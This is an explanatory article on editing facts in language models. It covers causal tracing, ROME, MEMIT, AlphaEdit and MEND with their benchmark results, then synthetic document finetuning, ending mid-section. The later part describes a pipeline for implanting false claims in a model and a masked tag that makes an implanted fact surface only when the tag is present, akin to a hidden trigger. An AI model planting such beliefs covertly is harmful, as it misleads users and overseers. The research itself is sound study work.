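# Editing facts in language models: changing what a model believes, and telling current facts from past ones

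## What it means to edit a fact in a language model

Knowledge editing means changing chosen facts in a trained language model while leaving the rest of its behaviour unchanged. A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, which people use to get answers to questions. Some of these answers are wrong from the start, and others become outdated after the model is trained. Researchers developed editing to correct such answers a few at a time, without retraining the model from scratch. They disagree about how a corrected answer should affect the rest of what the model believes, and understanding that disagreement requires a rough picture of how a model answers a factual question.

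### From a question to an answer

A model first cuts the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. What happens next depends on the model's weights: the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed afterwards. The weights belong to a stack of layers that work one after another. For each token the model keeps a list of numbers, the hidden state, and every layer adds something to it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write one such step as

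$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here *h* is the hidden state of token *i* after layer *l*, and the two additions come from the two parts of the layer. Attention (*a*) brings in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward part, or multi-layer perceptron (MLP, *m*), passes each token's hidden state separately through two large tables of weights. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. Given the words "The Space Needle is located in the city of", GPT gives "Seattle" the highest probability.

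"Seattle" appears nowhere in the prompt, so it must come from the weights. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) works through an idealised example, the unfinished sentence "Michael Jordan plays". Attention copies the information "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". In the MLP at that position, the first table of weights responds to the two names together, and the second adds the information that he plays basketball and is a Chicago Bulls player. Attention then carries this information to the position of "plays", where "basketball" becomes the likely next token. In the simplest version of this account, a single weight links Michael Jordan to basketball.

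Recall in real models is more complicated. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar route as the canonical picture but adds refinements, including that several mechanisms add up to produce one recalled fact. The route also differs between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) blocked layers one by one. Blocking early MLP layers removed most correct answers in GPT and LLaMA models, while in Qwen models blocking early attention layers also removed many. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) reports that no single layer or range of layers is responsible for a given fact. This matters for editing because methods that rewrite a fact in place rely on it having a specific location.

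### Why the answers go out of date

A language model's training text ends at a date called the training cutoff. After that date, the model's weights stay the same while presidents, chief executives and coaches change. A model with a 2024 cutoff was not trained on any text about who took office in 2025.

A model can also prefer an outdated fact to a newer one it has learned, because the text before the cutoff covers many years and contains both. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, tested four small open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) on 8,746 handovers of posts such as head of state, chief executive and head coach. When asked who holds the post, with no date in the question, the models rated the earlier holder as more probable in 53 to 54 per cent of cases. Much of this was because the models didn't know the newer name. By the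 study's own threshold, they could not produce it for between a third and nearly three quarters of the records. But in 4 to 10 per cent of the records where they could, the models preferred the old name when the question had no date and the new name when it had one. A one-line date prefix brought out the new name in 61 to 81 per cent of these cases. Hossain and colleagues suspect that models favour older holders because the training text mentions them more often, though they tested this only indirectly. They left out models with chat training, so their percentages may not carry over to the assistants that most people use.

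Retraining a large model on newer text can update its facts, but this takes an enormous amount of computation, and the model becomes outdated again after the next election or resignation. Fine-tuning, which continues the training of an existing model on a smaller body of new material, takes less computation. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, write that it can still need a lot of computing power and that, because nothing restrains the changes to the weights, the model may lose facts that were correct. Knowledge editing started as an attempt to avoid both problems.

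### Facts as triples

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, (s, r, o). For example, (United States, president, Joe Biden) was true until 20 January 2025. An edit changes only the object, turning (s, r, o) into (s, r, o*), here (United States, president, Donald Trump). To query a model for the object, researchers write the subject and relation as a prompt, such as "The president of the United States is", and read the object from the model's continuation.

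The same notation covers corrections, which replace something that was never true, updates, which record that the world has changed, and edits that are false. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of changing Barack Obama's birthplace from Hawaii to Kenya. Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, one of the two standard test sets, from false statements that would not have appeared in any model's training data, so that a model giving the new answer must have got it from the edit.

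What should an edited model do? Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, put it as a rule with two branches. Call the model before the edit *f* and the model after it *f<sub>e</sub>*, and let *y* be the new answer. Then, for any question *x*,

$$x \in I \;\Rightarrow\; f_e(x) = y, \qquad\qquad x \in O \;\Rightarrow\; f_e(x) = f(x)$$

The set *I* contains the questions within the scope of the edit, and *O* contains those outside it. The edited model gives the new answer to questions in *I* and answers questions in *O* exactly as before.

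### The four usual scores

Four scores measure how well an edited model follows this rule. Each is an average over many test questions. The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 when it is false.

Reliability is the share of edits for which the model gives the new answer to the very question that the edit targeted:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim E}\; \mathbb{1}\{\arg\max_{y'} f_e(y' \mid x) = y\}$$

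*E* is the set of edits, and the "arg max" gives the model's most probable answer. For the presidency, the question could be "Who is the president of the United States?", and the model passes if it answers "Trump".

Generalisation uses the same count on paraphrases, the set *N(E)*:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim N(E)}\; \mathbb{1}\{\arg\max_{y'} f_e(y' \mid x) = y\}$$

An edited model should also answer "Trump" when asked "Who is the head of government in the United States?" A model that has only learned to finish one particular sentence fails to answer this correctly.

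Locality is the share of unrelated questions, *O(E)*, on which the edited model agrees with the unedited one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim O(E)}\; \mathbb{1}\{f_e(y \mid x) = f(y \mid x)\}$$

Wang and colleagues give the example that editing a model's answer about the American president should not change its answer about the prime minister of the United Kingdom. The test compares the edited model's answer with the unedited model's, rather than with the correct answer. If the unedited model still names Rishi Sunak, who left office in July 2024, the edited model must also name him to pass.

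Portability returns to the first kind of count, this time on questions *P(E)* whose answers follow from the new fact by some reasoning:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P(E)}\; \mathbb{1}\{\arg\max_{y'} f_e(y' \mid x) = y\}$$

If an edit makes Donald Trump the current president of the United States, the model's answer to "Which party does the current president of the United States belong to?" should change from the Democrats to the Republicans. Yao and colleagues, who introduced the portability score, give the example of an edit that changes the software engineer Watts Humphrey's university from Trinity College to the University of Michigan. The model's answer about where he lived as a student should then change from Dublin to Ann Arbor. They kept only questions for which the model already knew the connecting fact, in this case that the university is in Ann Arbor, so that a failure could be attributed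 to the edit rather than to missing knowledge. Their portability tests also include other names for the same subject and questions that reverse the relation, such as "Of which country is Donald Trump president?" Ren and colleagues note that many editing studies do not measure portability.

An edited model can score high on reliability and very low on locality. When Yao and colleagues fine-tuned a single layer of GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, on edits from CounterFact, reliability was 99.9 per cent and locality was 1.0 per cent. The model had learned the new facts, but almost every answer that should have stayed the same had changed. Locality scores also depend on which unrelated questions a benchmark contains, since nobody can test them all. T-Patcher, a method that adds one artificial neuron for each mistake, scored 96 per cent for locality on GPT-J with zsRE, the other standard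 test set, but 8 per cent with CounterFact. zsRE takes its unrelated questions from a general collection, while CounterFact takes them from facts much like the edited ones.

The usual test procedure is also easier for an editing method than real use would be. A tester makes one edit, scores the result, and undoes the edit before making the next, whereas an operator keeping a model up to date would have to leave every edit in place.

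### A question that the scores leave out

The presidency shows a gap that no choice of unrelated questions of the usual sort would fill. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM Edit*, use the handover from Biden to Trump to set out what a model should be able to do after an update. Three questions cover it:

- Who is president of the United States in 2025? (Trump)
- Who was president of the United States in 2023? (Biden)
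- Who is president of the United States? (Trump)

The last question is undated, so people would normally take it to be about the present. Giving only the year makes the 2025 question slightly imprecise, since Biden was in office for the first 20 days of 2025. Huang and colleagues use exact days in their test set for that reason.

Reliability and generalisation cover the undated question and its paraphrases, which could mention the year 2025. They don't cover 2023, because they count only the new answer, Trump, as correct. Portability tests what follows from Trump being president now, which doesn't include who was president two years earlier. Locality tests whether answers that should stay the same do, and it could in principle include the 2023 question, since the old model answered Biden and the edited model should too. But locality is defined to cover only questions unrelated to the edit,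 and the 2023 question has the same subject and relation as the edit. Wang and colleagues define an edit's scope as all the wordings that go with its subject and relation. Read literally, that puts the 2023 question in scope, where only Trump counts as correct.

The problem starts with the triple, which has no place for a date. CounterFact and zsRE have the same problem. Huang and colleagues point out that both treat an edit as replacing one object with another, without regard to time. An editing method could therefore erase all knowledge of Biden's term from a model and still get full marks on all four scores.

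In 2023, Wang and colleagues illustrated editing by changing the American president from Trump to Biden. In 2026, Huang and colleagues described an edit from Biden to Trump. Applying the two edits in order would return the triple to its original state, with no record that Biden had held the office in between.

### What "belief" means here

People who work on editing often speak of changing what a model believes. In 2025, researchers who implant facts by training models on machine-written documents adopted a working definition that is good enough to start with: a model believes a claim if it consistently behaves in accordance with that claim. The definition doesn't require inner conviction, and anyone with access to a model can check whether the model meets it.

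Most of the difficulty comes from the word "consistently". A high reliability score shows only that the model gives one answer to one wording of a question. *ViAdminShift* (2026), a benchmark built on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, cites earlier work in which models often picked the current answer from a list of choices but then gave an outdated one in their own words. The office-holders that Hossain and colleagues studied raise a similar problem. If a model names the new chief executive only when the question contains a date, then by the behavioural definition it does not believe, or does not fully believe, that she is in charge, even though her name is in the weights.

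Beckmann suggests borrowing philosophy's distinction between occurrent and dispositional beliefs for cases like this. An occurrent belief is active while the model works on a particular question, and would show up in its hidden states. A dispositional belief is a standing association in the weights that persists whether or not anyone asks about it. He offers this as a proposal for others to work out, and the behavioural definition does not depend on it. The distinction helps explain why some researchers want evidence beyond a model's answers. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025), for example, measures how deeply a model holds an implanted fact, though whether such measures capture anything new is disputed.

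There are four main views of how to change a model's beliefs. One is to rewrite the stored fact in the weights. Another is to train the model on documents that take the new fact for granted. A third is to keep facts that change in text outside the model, which it can look up when asked a question. A more recent view is to treat an update as a new entry on a timeline and keep the old entry. Supporters of these views disagree about whether the model also accepts the consequences of an edit, whether the model still knows what used to be true, and whether a new way of measuring belief shows that there is something new to measure.

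## The view that a fact can be rewritten where it is stored

Locate-and-edit methods start from the claim that a model's answer to a question, such as who the American president is, depends on an association held in particular weights. If so, changing those weights in the right way should change the answer in every wording of the question and leave other answers alone. Such an edit needs no training documents, only the new fact as a triple and a prompt to elicit it. The model stays the same size and runs at the same speed, and whoever makes the edit can list exactly which weights changed and by how much. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, hoped that such methods would also help people control and audit models.

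To make good on the claim, supporters have to find the association and then show that rewriting it there works.

### Finding where a model recalls a fact

Meng and colleagues looked for the place with causal tracing, an experiment that damages a model's input and then repairs one internal state at a time. They worked mainly with GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights in 48 layers. Take the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should continue with "Seattle". The model processes it three times:

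- In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally, and the experimenters save the hidden state of every token after every layer.
- In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle" before these enter the first layer. The model loses track of what the sentence is about, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
- In the restored run, the noise stays, but at one token and one layer the experimenters put back the state they saved from the clean run. All later computation continues as usual. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, the restored state carried information that the answer depends on.

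Write P[*o*] for the probability of the right answer in the clean run and P<sub>∗</sub>[*o*] for its probability in the corrupted run. The total effect of the noise and the indirect effect of a single state *h* are then

$$\text{TE} = P[o] - P_*[o], \qquad\qquad \text{IE}(h) = P_{*,\,\text{clean } h}[o] - P_*[o]$$

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) shows one trace of a Space Needle prompt in which the noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring one state raised the probability to 0.5, that state's indirect effect would be 0.499.

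Repeating the restored run for every token and layer maps where the answer comes from. Meng and colleagues averaged such maps over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. Noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0 to 8.5 per cent. Restoring one hidden state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of the loss. States just before the answer also mattered, as expected, because the model's output is computed from them. The new finding was the strong effect at the subject's name, often well before the end of the sentence.

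They then tested the two parts of each layer, the MLP and attention, separately. Restoring only MLP outputs at the subject's last token recovered up to 6.6 points, against 1.6 for attention. They had to restore about ten neighbouring layers at a time because restoring a single MLP output made almost no difference. They also restored a clean hidden state while freezing the MLPs at that token in their corrupted condition. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, so these states had helped only because MLPs in higher layers processed them. Freezing attention instead did not remove the effect.

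Individual facts don't always fit the average. When GPT-2 XL recalls who makes Windows Media Player, the decisive token is "Windows" rather than the last token of the name, "Player". But in 2026, Huang and colleagues traced facts in a newer model, LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, and again found that the subject had its strongest effects in early MLP layers (4 to 8), at the last token of its name.

### A layer as a memory

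There was already a reason to expect facts in the MLPs. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) pointed out that the two tables of weights in an MLP do almost the same arithmetic as a key-value memory, a device that compares an input with a list of keys and returns the values of those that match. Leaving out some constants, the output for an input *x* is

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \phi(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

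Each *k<sub>i</sub>* comes from the first table and each *v<sub>i</sub>* from the second, and φ is a simple function that passes on strong matches and suppresses weak ones. The paper conjectured that each key detects a pattern in the text and that its value encodes which words tend to follow. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still starts from this description.

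Meng and colleagues use the words differently, and the rest of this account follows their usage. They treat the whole second table, *W*, as the memory. The key *k* is the full list of numbers that the first table produces when the model reaches the end of the subject's name, and the value is the vector *Wk* that the layer then adds to the hidden state. They hypothesize that this value carries properties of the subject, which attention later copies to the end of the sentence.

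Treating *W* as a memory requires few assumptions about the model. Any matrix links input vectors to output vectors, and researchers studied such linear memories as early as 1972. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applied the same editing technique to Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer.

### Rewriting one fact

Meng and colleagues based Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) on this view. ROME changes one matrix in one middle layer. To obtain the key *k*<sub>∗</sub> for the United States, they run the model on 50 short texts that each begin with a different random opening and end with the subject's name, then average the results. The average is meant to represent the subject wherever it appears.

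Nobody knows in advance which vector would make the model say "Trump", so ROME searches for it. The search starts from the layer's normal output and adjusts it by gradient descent, the same step-by-step procedure that trains models, except that here the weights stay fixed. It looks for the vector *z* that minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_{z}\left[o^{*} \mid x_j + p\right] \;+\; D_{\text{KL}}\left(P_{z}[\,\cdot \mid p'] \,\|\, P[\,\cdot \mid p']\right)$$

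*P<sub>z</sub>* is the model's prediction when *z* replaces the layer's output at the subject's last token. The first term is small when the model gives the new object *o*\* a high probability after the prompt *p*, "The president of the United States is", whatever opening *x<sub>j</sub>* comes before it. The second term measures how much the model's continuation of *p'*, "The United States is a", differs from the original. This term is needed because the key represents the country, not the presidency, so the model also uses the same value to answer other questions about the United States. The *z* found by the search is the target value *v*<sub>∗</sub>.

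What remains is to make the matrix return *v*<sub>∗</sub> for *k*<sub>∗</sub> while disturbing everything else as little as possible. Let the columns of *K* be the keys that the layer already stores and the columns of *V* their values. Meng and colleagues assume that training has left *W* as the matrix that fits these pairs with the least squared error, which means that

$$W K K^{T} = V K^{T}$$

The new matrix *Ŵ* should fit the old pairs as well as it can while fitting the new one exactly:

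$$\min_{\hat W} \|\hat W K - V\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat W k_* = v_*$$

Since *W* already fits the old pairs best, this amounts to changing the layer's outputs for the old keys as little as possible. The standard method of Lagrange multipliers handles the constraint by introducing an unknown vector Λ. Setting the derivative with respect to *Ŵ* to zero gives

$$\hat W K K^{T} = V K^{T} + \Lambda k_*^{T}$$

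Subtracting the equation for *W* and writing *C* for *KK<sup>T</sup>* leaves (*Ŵ* − *W*)*C* = Λ*k*<sub>∗</sub><sup>T</sup>. Multiplying by the inverse of *C*, and then choosing Λ so that the constraint holds, gives the complete update:

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}, \qquad\qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - W k_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T} k_*}$$

The numerator is the error that the old matrix makes on the new fact. The change to *W* is a column of numbers multiplied by a row, which makes it a rank-one matrix and gives the method its name. *C* is the uncentred covariance of the keys and describes which directions they usually point in. Nobody can list every key a model learned in training, so Meng and colleagues estimate *C* from Wikipedia text.

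A two-dimensional example shows the update at work. Let (1, 0) be the key for the United States and (0, 1) the key for France. Take *C* to be the identity matrix, so that it has no influence, and start from

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The key for the United States now returns (2, 0); suppose that this leads to "Biden". The search has found that (0, 3) would lead to "Trump". The error to correct is (0, 3) − (2, 0) = (−2, 3), and the denominator is 1, so

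$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -2 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The key (1, 0) now returns (0, 3), and the key for France still returns (0, 1). The edit also changes what is returned for a subject whose key lies between the two. The key (0.6, 0.8) returned (1.2, 0.8) before the edit and now returns (0, 2.6), because it overlaps with the edited key and receives six tenths of the correction. This is why tests with closely related subjects are hard to pass. The old value is gone from this matrix, since the top row is now zero and no key can return (2, 0).

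*C* matters when keys overlap. Suppose the edited key is (1, 1) and ordinary text produces keys along the second axis much more often than along the first, so that *C* has 1 and 9 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The key (0, 1) would receive half of the correction without *C*, but it receives a tenth with it, because the formula puts most of the change along the first axis, where other keys are less common.

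### Many facts and several layers

ROME writes one fact at a time, and its exact constraint makes no allowance for thousands of new facts that compete for the same matrix. MEMIT, the method of *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, drops the constraint. It puts the new keys in a matrix *K*<sub>1</sub> and their target values in *M*<sub>1</sub>, and looks for the matrix that has the least total squared error on old and new pairs together. The same algebra as before then gives

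$$\Delta = R K_1^{T}\left(C_0 + K_1 K_1^{T}\right)^{-1}, \qquad\qquad R = M_1 - W K_1$$

Here Δ is the change to *W*, and *R* contains the errors that the old matrix makes on the new facts. *C*<sub>0</sub> is again the covariance of ordinary keys, now multiplied by a number that sets how much weight old facts get relative to new ones. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes ROME and MEMIT as two versions of one objective, with an equality constraint in ROME and a least-squares penalty in MEMIT. In the toy example, with *C*<sub>0</sub> equal to the identity, MEMIT's formula would make the key for the United States return (1, 1.5), halfway between the old value and the new one.

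MEMIT also spreads each edit over the layers identified by tracing, which are the six layers from 3 to 8 in GPT-J. It searches for the hidden state that the subject should have after layer 8, then works upwards from layer 3. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the required change. MEMIT then recomputes the hidden states, and layer 4 supplies a fifth of what is still missing, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. Spreading the edit keeps the change to each layer's weights small, and earlier research had found that edits are more robust when the weight changes are small.

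Meng and colleagues don't allow a list of edits for MEMIT to contain two different objects for the same subject and relation, because they count this as a conflict. MEMIT as they define it therefore can't write "Biden, until January 2025" and "Trump, since then" into a model as two entries under one relation.

### Keeping clear of old facts

MEMIT's formula trades errors on new facts against errors on old ones. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tried to avoid this tradeoff by allowing only changes that don't affect the values of old keys. If *K*<sub>0</sub> contains the keys to preserve, a change Δ meets this condition whenever Δ*K*<sub>0</sub> = 0. Fang and colleagues describe such changes as lying in the null space of *K*<sub>0</sub>.

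To get there, AlphaEdit collects keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and finds the directions in which these keys hardly vary. From those directions it builds a projection matrix *P*, which removes from any change the part that would affect the collected keys. In the toy example, if France's key (0, 1) is the only one to preserve, then

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying any change by this *P* sets its second column to zero, so the key for France must go on returning (0, 1). The full solution adds a term for the keys of earlier edits, *K<sub>p</sub>*, so that a new batch does not undo the previous ones, and an identity matrix *I* to limit the size of the change:

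$$\Delta = R K_1^{T} P\left(K_p K_p^{T} P + K_1 K_1^{T} P + I\right)^{-1}$$

Fang and colleagues prove that the projection leaves preserved knowledge unchanged. In practice this holds only approximately, because real keys vary at least slightly in almost every direction and the method treats variation below a small threshold as zero. The proof also applies only to the keys in the sample, so a fact whose key points in a direction the sample doesn't cover isn't protected.

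### Editors that learn to edit

Another family of methods trains a second network to do the editing. The best known, MEND, from *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021), starts with an ordinary fine-tuning gradient, the list of small weight changes that would make the new answer more likely. Applying that gradient directly tends to damage other answers, so small editor networks, one for each edited layer, learn to transform it into a more targeted change. According to *PropMEND* (2025), each round of training computes the gradient for a new fact, modifies it and applies it to the model, and the practice set also includes a rewording of each edit and an unrelated question. For a single example, a layer's gradient is a rank-one matrix, so the editor can work with two vectors instead of a full matrix, which would be too large to process. MEND makes an edit in a single step, and nobody has to locate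 the fact in the model first. However, *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (2023) notes that it deteriorates as edits move the model away from the exact weights it was trained on. A later editor, MALMEN, can handle thousands of facts at once, and PropMEND changes the training so that edits carry over better to related questions.

### How well the edits worked

The original results come from small, old models, mostly GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They are still the best evidence for the method because they test it under the conditions it was designed for. On 7,500 CounterFact edits to GPT-2 XL, each tested alone, ROME made the new object more probable than the old one for 100.0 per cent of the edited prompts and 96.4 per cent of their paraphrases. For closely related subjects, the right answer was still more probable in 75.4 per cent of cases, against 78.1 per cent before editing. Ordinary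 fine-tuning did as well on the edited prompts but lowered the figure for related subjects to 40.4 per cent.

The table gives the same three scores for GPT-J, in per cent. Before editing, they were about 16, 18 and 83.

| Test on CounterFact | Method | New answer preferred | Preferred in paraphrases | Related subjects correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One edit at a time | ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |
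| | Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| | MEND | 97.4 | 53.6 | 53.9 |
| 10,000 edits | MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |
| | Fine-tuning | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 |
| | ROME | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| | MEND | 15.7 | 18.5 | 83.0 |
| 2,000 edits in batches of 100 | AlphaEdit | 99.8 | 96.4 | 75.5 |
| | MEMIT | 98.6 | 95.5 | 63.6 |

After 10,000 edits made one after another, ROME scored the same as choosing at random between the two objects. MEND scored high on related subjects because it had hardly changed the model. The fine-tuned model had respectable scores in the table but could no longer write normal text. MEMIT also edited GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion weights, with scores of 97.2, 82.2 and 70.8 per cent. Its 10,000 edits to GPT-J took 7.4 hours, or less than three seconds per fact. MEND made the same number of edits in 98 seconds, but they had little effect.

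These scores are more lenient than reliability as Yao, Wang and colleagues define it, because the new object only has to be more probable than the old one, not the model's most probable answer. The zsRE test does require the most probable answer to be correct, and GPT-J still got 96.7 per cent of 10,000 facts right after editing with MEMIT, up from 26.4 per cent before.

Text that the edited models wrote freely shows more of what an edit does. Meng and colleagues used ROME to change the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine in GPT-2 XL. The model then wrote that Curie had collaborated with "a fellow physician", Joseph Lister, and elsewhere that he had invented the first vaccine. It still placed another physicist, Robert Millikan, in astronomy, as it had before the edit, whereas after an edit with MEND it described Millikan as a medical scientist too. The ROME edit therefore affected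 sentences that had not been used to make it, though the model invented the details. Fifteen volunteers compared text from models edited with ROME and with a constrained form of fine-tuning. They were 1.8 times as likely to find ROME's text more consistent with the new fact, but they found it somewhat less fluent.

AlphaEdit's largest gains were on the newer LLaMA-3 with eight billion weights. After 2,000 edits, it scored 98.9 per cent on the edited prompts, against 65.7 for MEMIT. But the score for related subjects fell from 89.5 to 67.9 per cent, which shows how much the proof does not cover. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed the editing scores on all three original models but could not reproduce the reported consistency of the generated text, which was 3.4 instead of 32.4 for LLaMA-3. The method's advantage was uneven on newer model families,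 which they attributed to differences in how those models arrange their weights. In longer runs, performance declined after about 5,000 edits. Yao, Chen and colleagues, in an undated progress report, also call the edited model's output unsatisfactory in realistic use, despite its high benchmark scores.

### Does the location matter?

Hase and colleagues accept that ROME and MEMIT change answers but dispute the explanation. Meng and colleagues chose which layers to edit from traces averaged over many facts. When Hase and colleagues individually traced 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly, many appeared to be stored outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. If an edit works by replacing a fact where the model stores it, it should work best at the layer where tracing locates that fact.

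They tested this by editing each fact with ROME at nine different layers. For each edit, they measured how much of the possible rise in the new answer's probability it achieved:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}}(o^{*}) - p_{\text{before}}(o^{*})}{1 - p_{\text{before}}(o^{*})}$$

At layer 6, ROME's usual layer in GPT-J, facts with a stronger trace were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7 per cent of the variation in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8 per cent.

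ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But they found the same result with scores for paraphrases and related subjects, with GPT-2 XL, and with zsRE. They also tried other tasks and methods, including MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning. One task was to erase a fact instead of replacing it, such as making the model less likely to say that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Spain. Knowing where a fact is should help most with removing it. Over all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variation on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It helped most in an artificial task that copied the tracing experiment, in which the edit had to make the model give the right answer when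 noise hid the subject's name.

Defenders can answer that tracing was never meant to choose a layer for each fact. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well. If so, the layer where training happened to put a fact doesn't indicate where a new one will fit. Tracing should predict the general region, and it did that well. When Meng and colleagues tried ROME at every layer and token of GPT-2 XL, edits worked best at the last token of the subject's name and carried over to paraphrases best at layer 18, close to where the MLPs had their largest traced effect. Hase and colleagues grant much of this. They credit tracing with revealing the role of that token and of the MLPs, and they suggest a similar hypothesis, that many layers could store a fact and some happen to do so. In their view, tracing shows where information travels while a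 model answers, and where to intervene to change the answer is a separate question.

The two groups differ over how interchangeable the layers are. Meng and colleagues cite evidence that swapping the order of layers barely changes a model's behaviour, while Hase and colleagues cite evidence that arbitrary swaps badly damage it. If they do, it is puzzling that edits succeed at so many layers. Hase and colleagues leave this question open, but suggest that a strong enough edit at one layer can override what five or ten other layers contribute. Locate-and-edit would then still work as a way of changing answers, but it might not replace the stored fact. In the toy example, the old value vanished from the only matrix, whereas a real model that now answers "Trump" could still hold "Biden" in layers that the edit did not change.

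## The view that beliefs change through training on documents

In synthetic document finetuning (SDF), researchers have a language model write thousands of documents that take the new fact for granted, then train the target model on them as if they were ordinary web text. Gradient descent determines which weights change, so the researchers don't need to know where the model stores the fact.

Supporters of this approach think of a belief as a set of related expectations. Someone who believes that Donald Trump is president also expects to see his signature on new laws, Republicans in the cabinet and his name in reports of state visits. The triple (United States, president, Donald Trump) contains none of these expectations. A model learned similar expectations about Joe Biden from many texts, including some on other subjects that mentioned his office in passing. They think a model should learn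 a new belief in the same way.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to train on documents rather than sample conversations. It suggests that a model gets its knowledge mainly from documents during pretraining, the long first stage of training, and learns from conversations how to use that knowledge. A conversation in which an assistant states something new could teach the model that the statement is true, but it could also teach the model that the assistant makes things up when asked about the topic.

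### From one claim to thousands of documents

Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, set out a pipeline that several later studies adapt. Most of them worked at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. One of their test claims was that cakes should bake at 450 degrees Fahrenheit with frozen butter in the batter. The pipeline turns such a claim into training text in six steps:

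1. The researchers supply a "universe context", a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true.
2. They condense it into a list of key facts.
3. For each key fact, a language model brainstorms types of document that might mention it online, such as a recipe blog or a catering-school handout.
4. It expands each type into more specific ideas.
5. It writes several documents for each idea.
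6. It criticises and rewrites each document, removing placeholder text and any slip that states the true fact.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used 11 key facts, 75 document types per fact and 40 ideas per type, for a total of 33,000 ideas. Each idea led to one to ten documents, so there must have been between 33,000 and 330,000 documents.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, also vary how the claim appears in each document. It may be stated outright, elaborated with supporting detail, assumed as background or mentioned in passing. Combined with 18 document types, six styles and three lengths, these four treatments give 1,296 possible combinations for a single fact.

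### Training on the documents

The model then trains on the documents as it once trained on web text, by predicting each token from the ones before it. For a document with tokens *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x<sub>T</sub>*, training lowers

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \log P\left(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}\right)$$

In the basic method, every *m<sub>t</sub>* is 1, so every token counts toward the loss. The model learns to continue the text, with no questions or approved answers. Wang and colleagues usually trained the model on 40,000 documents, using each one once.

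Most SDF studies leave the original weights in place and train a small addition to them, a technique known as LoRA (low-rank adaptation). A matrix *W* becomes

$$\hat W = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

where *B* has only *r* columns and *A* only *r* rows. Wang and colleagues set *r* to 64 and α to 128 for open-weight models. ROME's update has the same form with *r* equal to 1, but it changes one matrix in one layer, whereas SDF usually changes matrices throughout the model. Training all the weights of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, inserted beliefs more strongly than LoRA did.

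A model trained on 40,000 documents about cakes may start to mention cakes in unrelated conversations. Slocum and colleagues recommend two precautions, which Højmark and Scheurer (2026) explain in *Practical Learnings from Synthetic Document Finetuning*. One is to put a fixed tag at the start of every synthetic document and mask it by setting *m<sub>t</sub>* to 0 for the tag's tokens. The model gets the tag as input but does not learn to write it. It learns to bring up the new fact when the tag is present, and since users never type the tag, it doesn't tend to bring up the fact in unrelated conversations.

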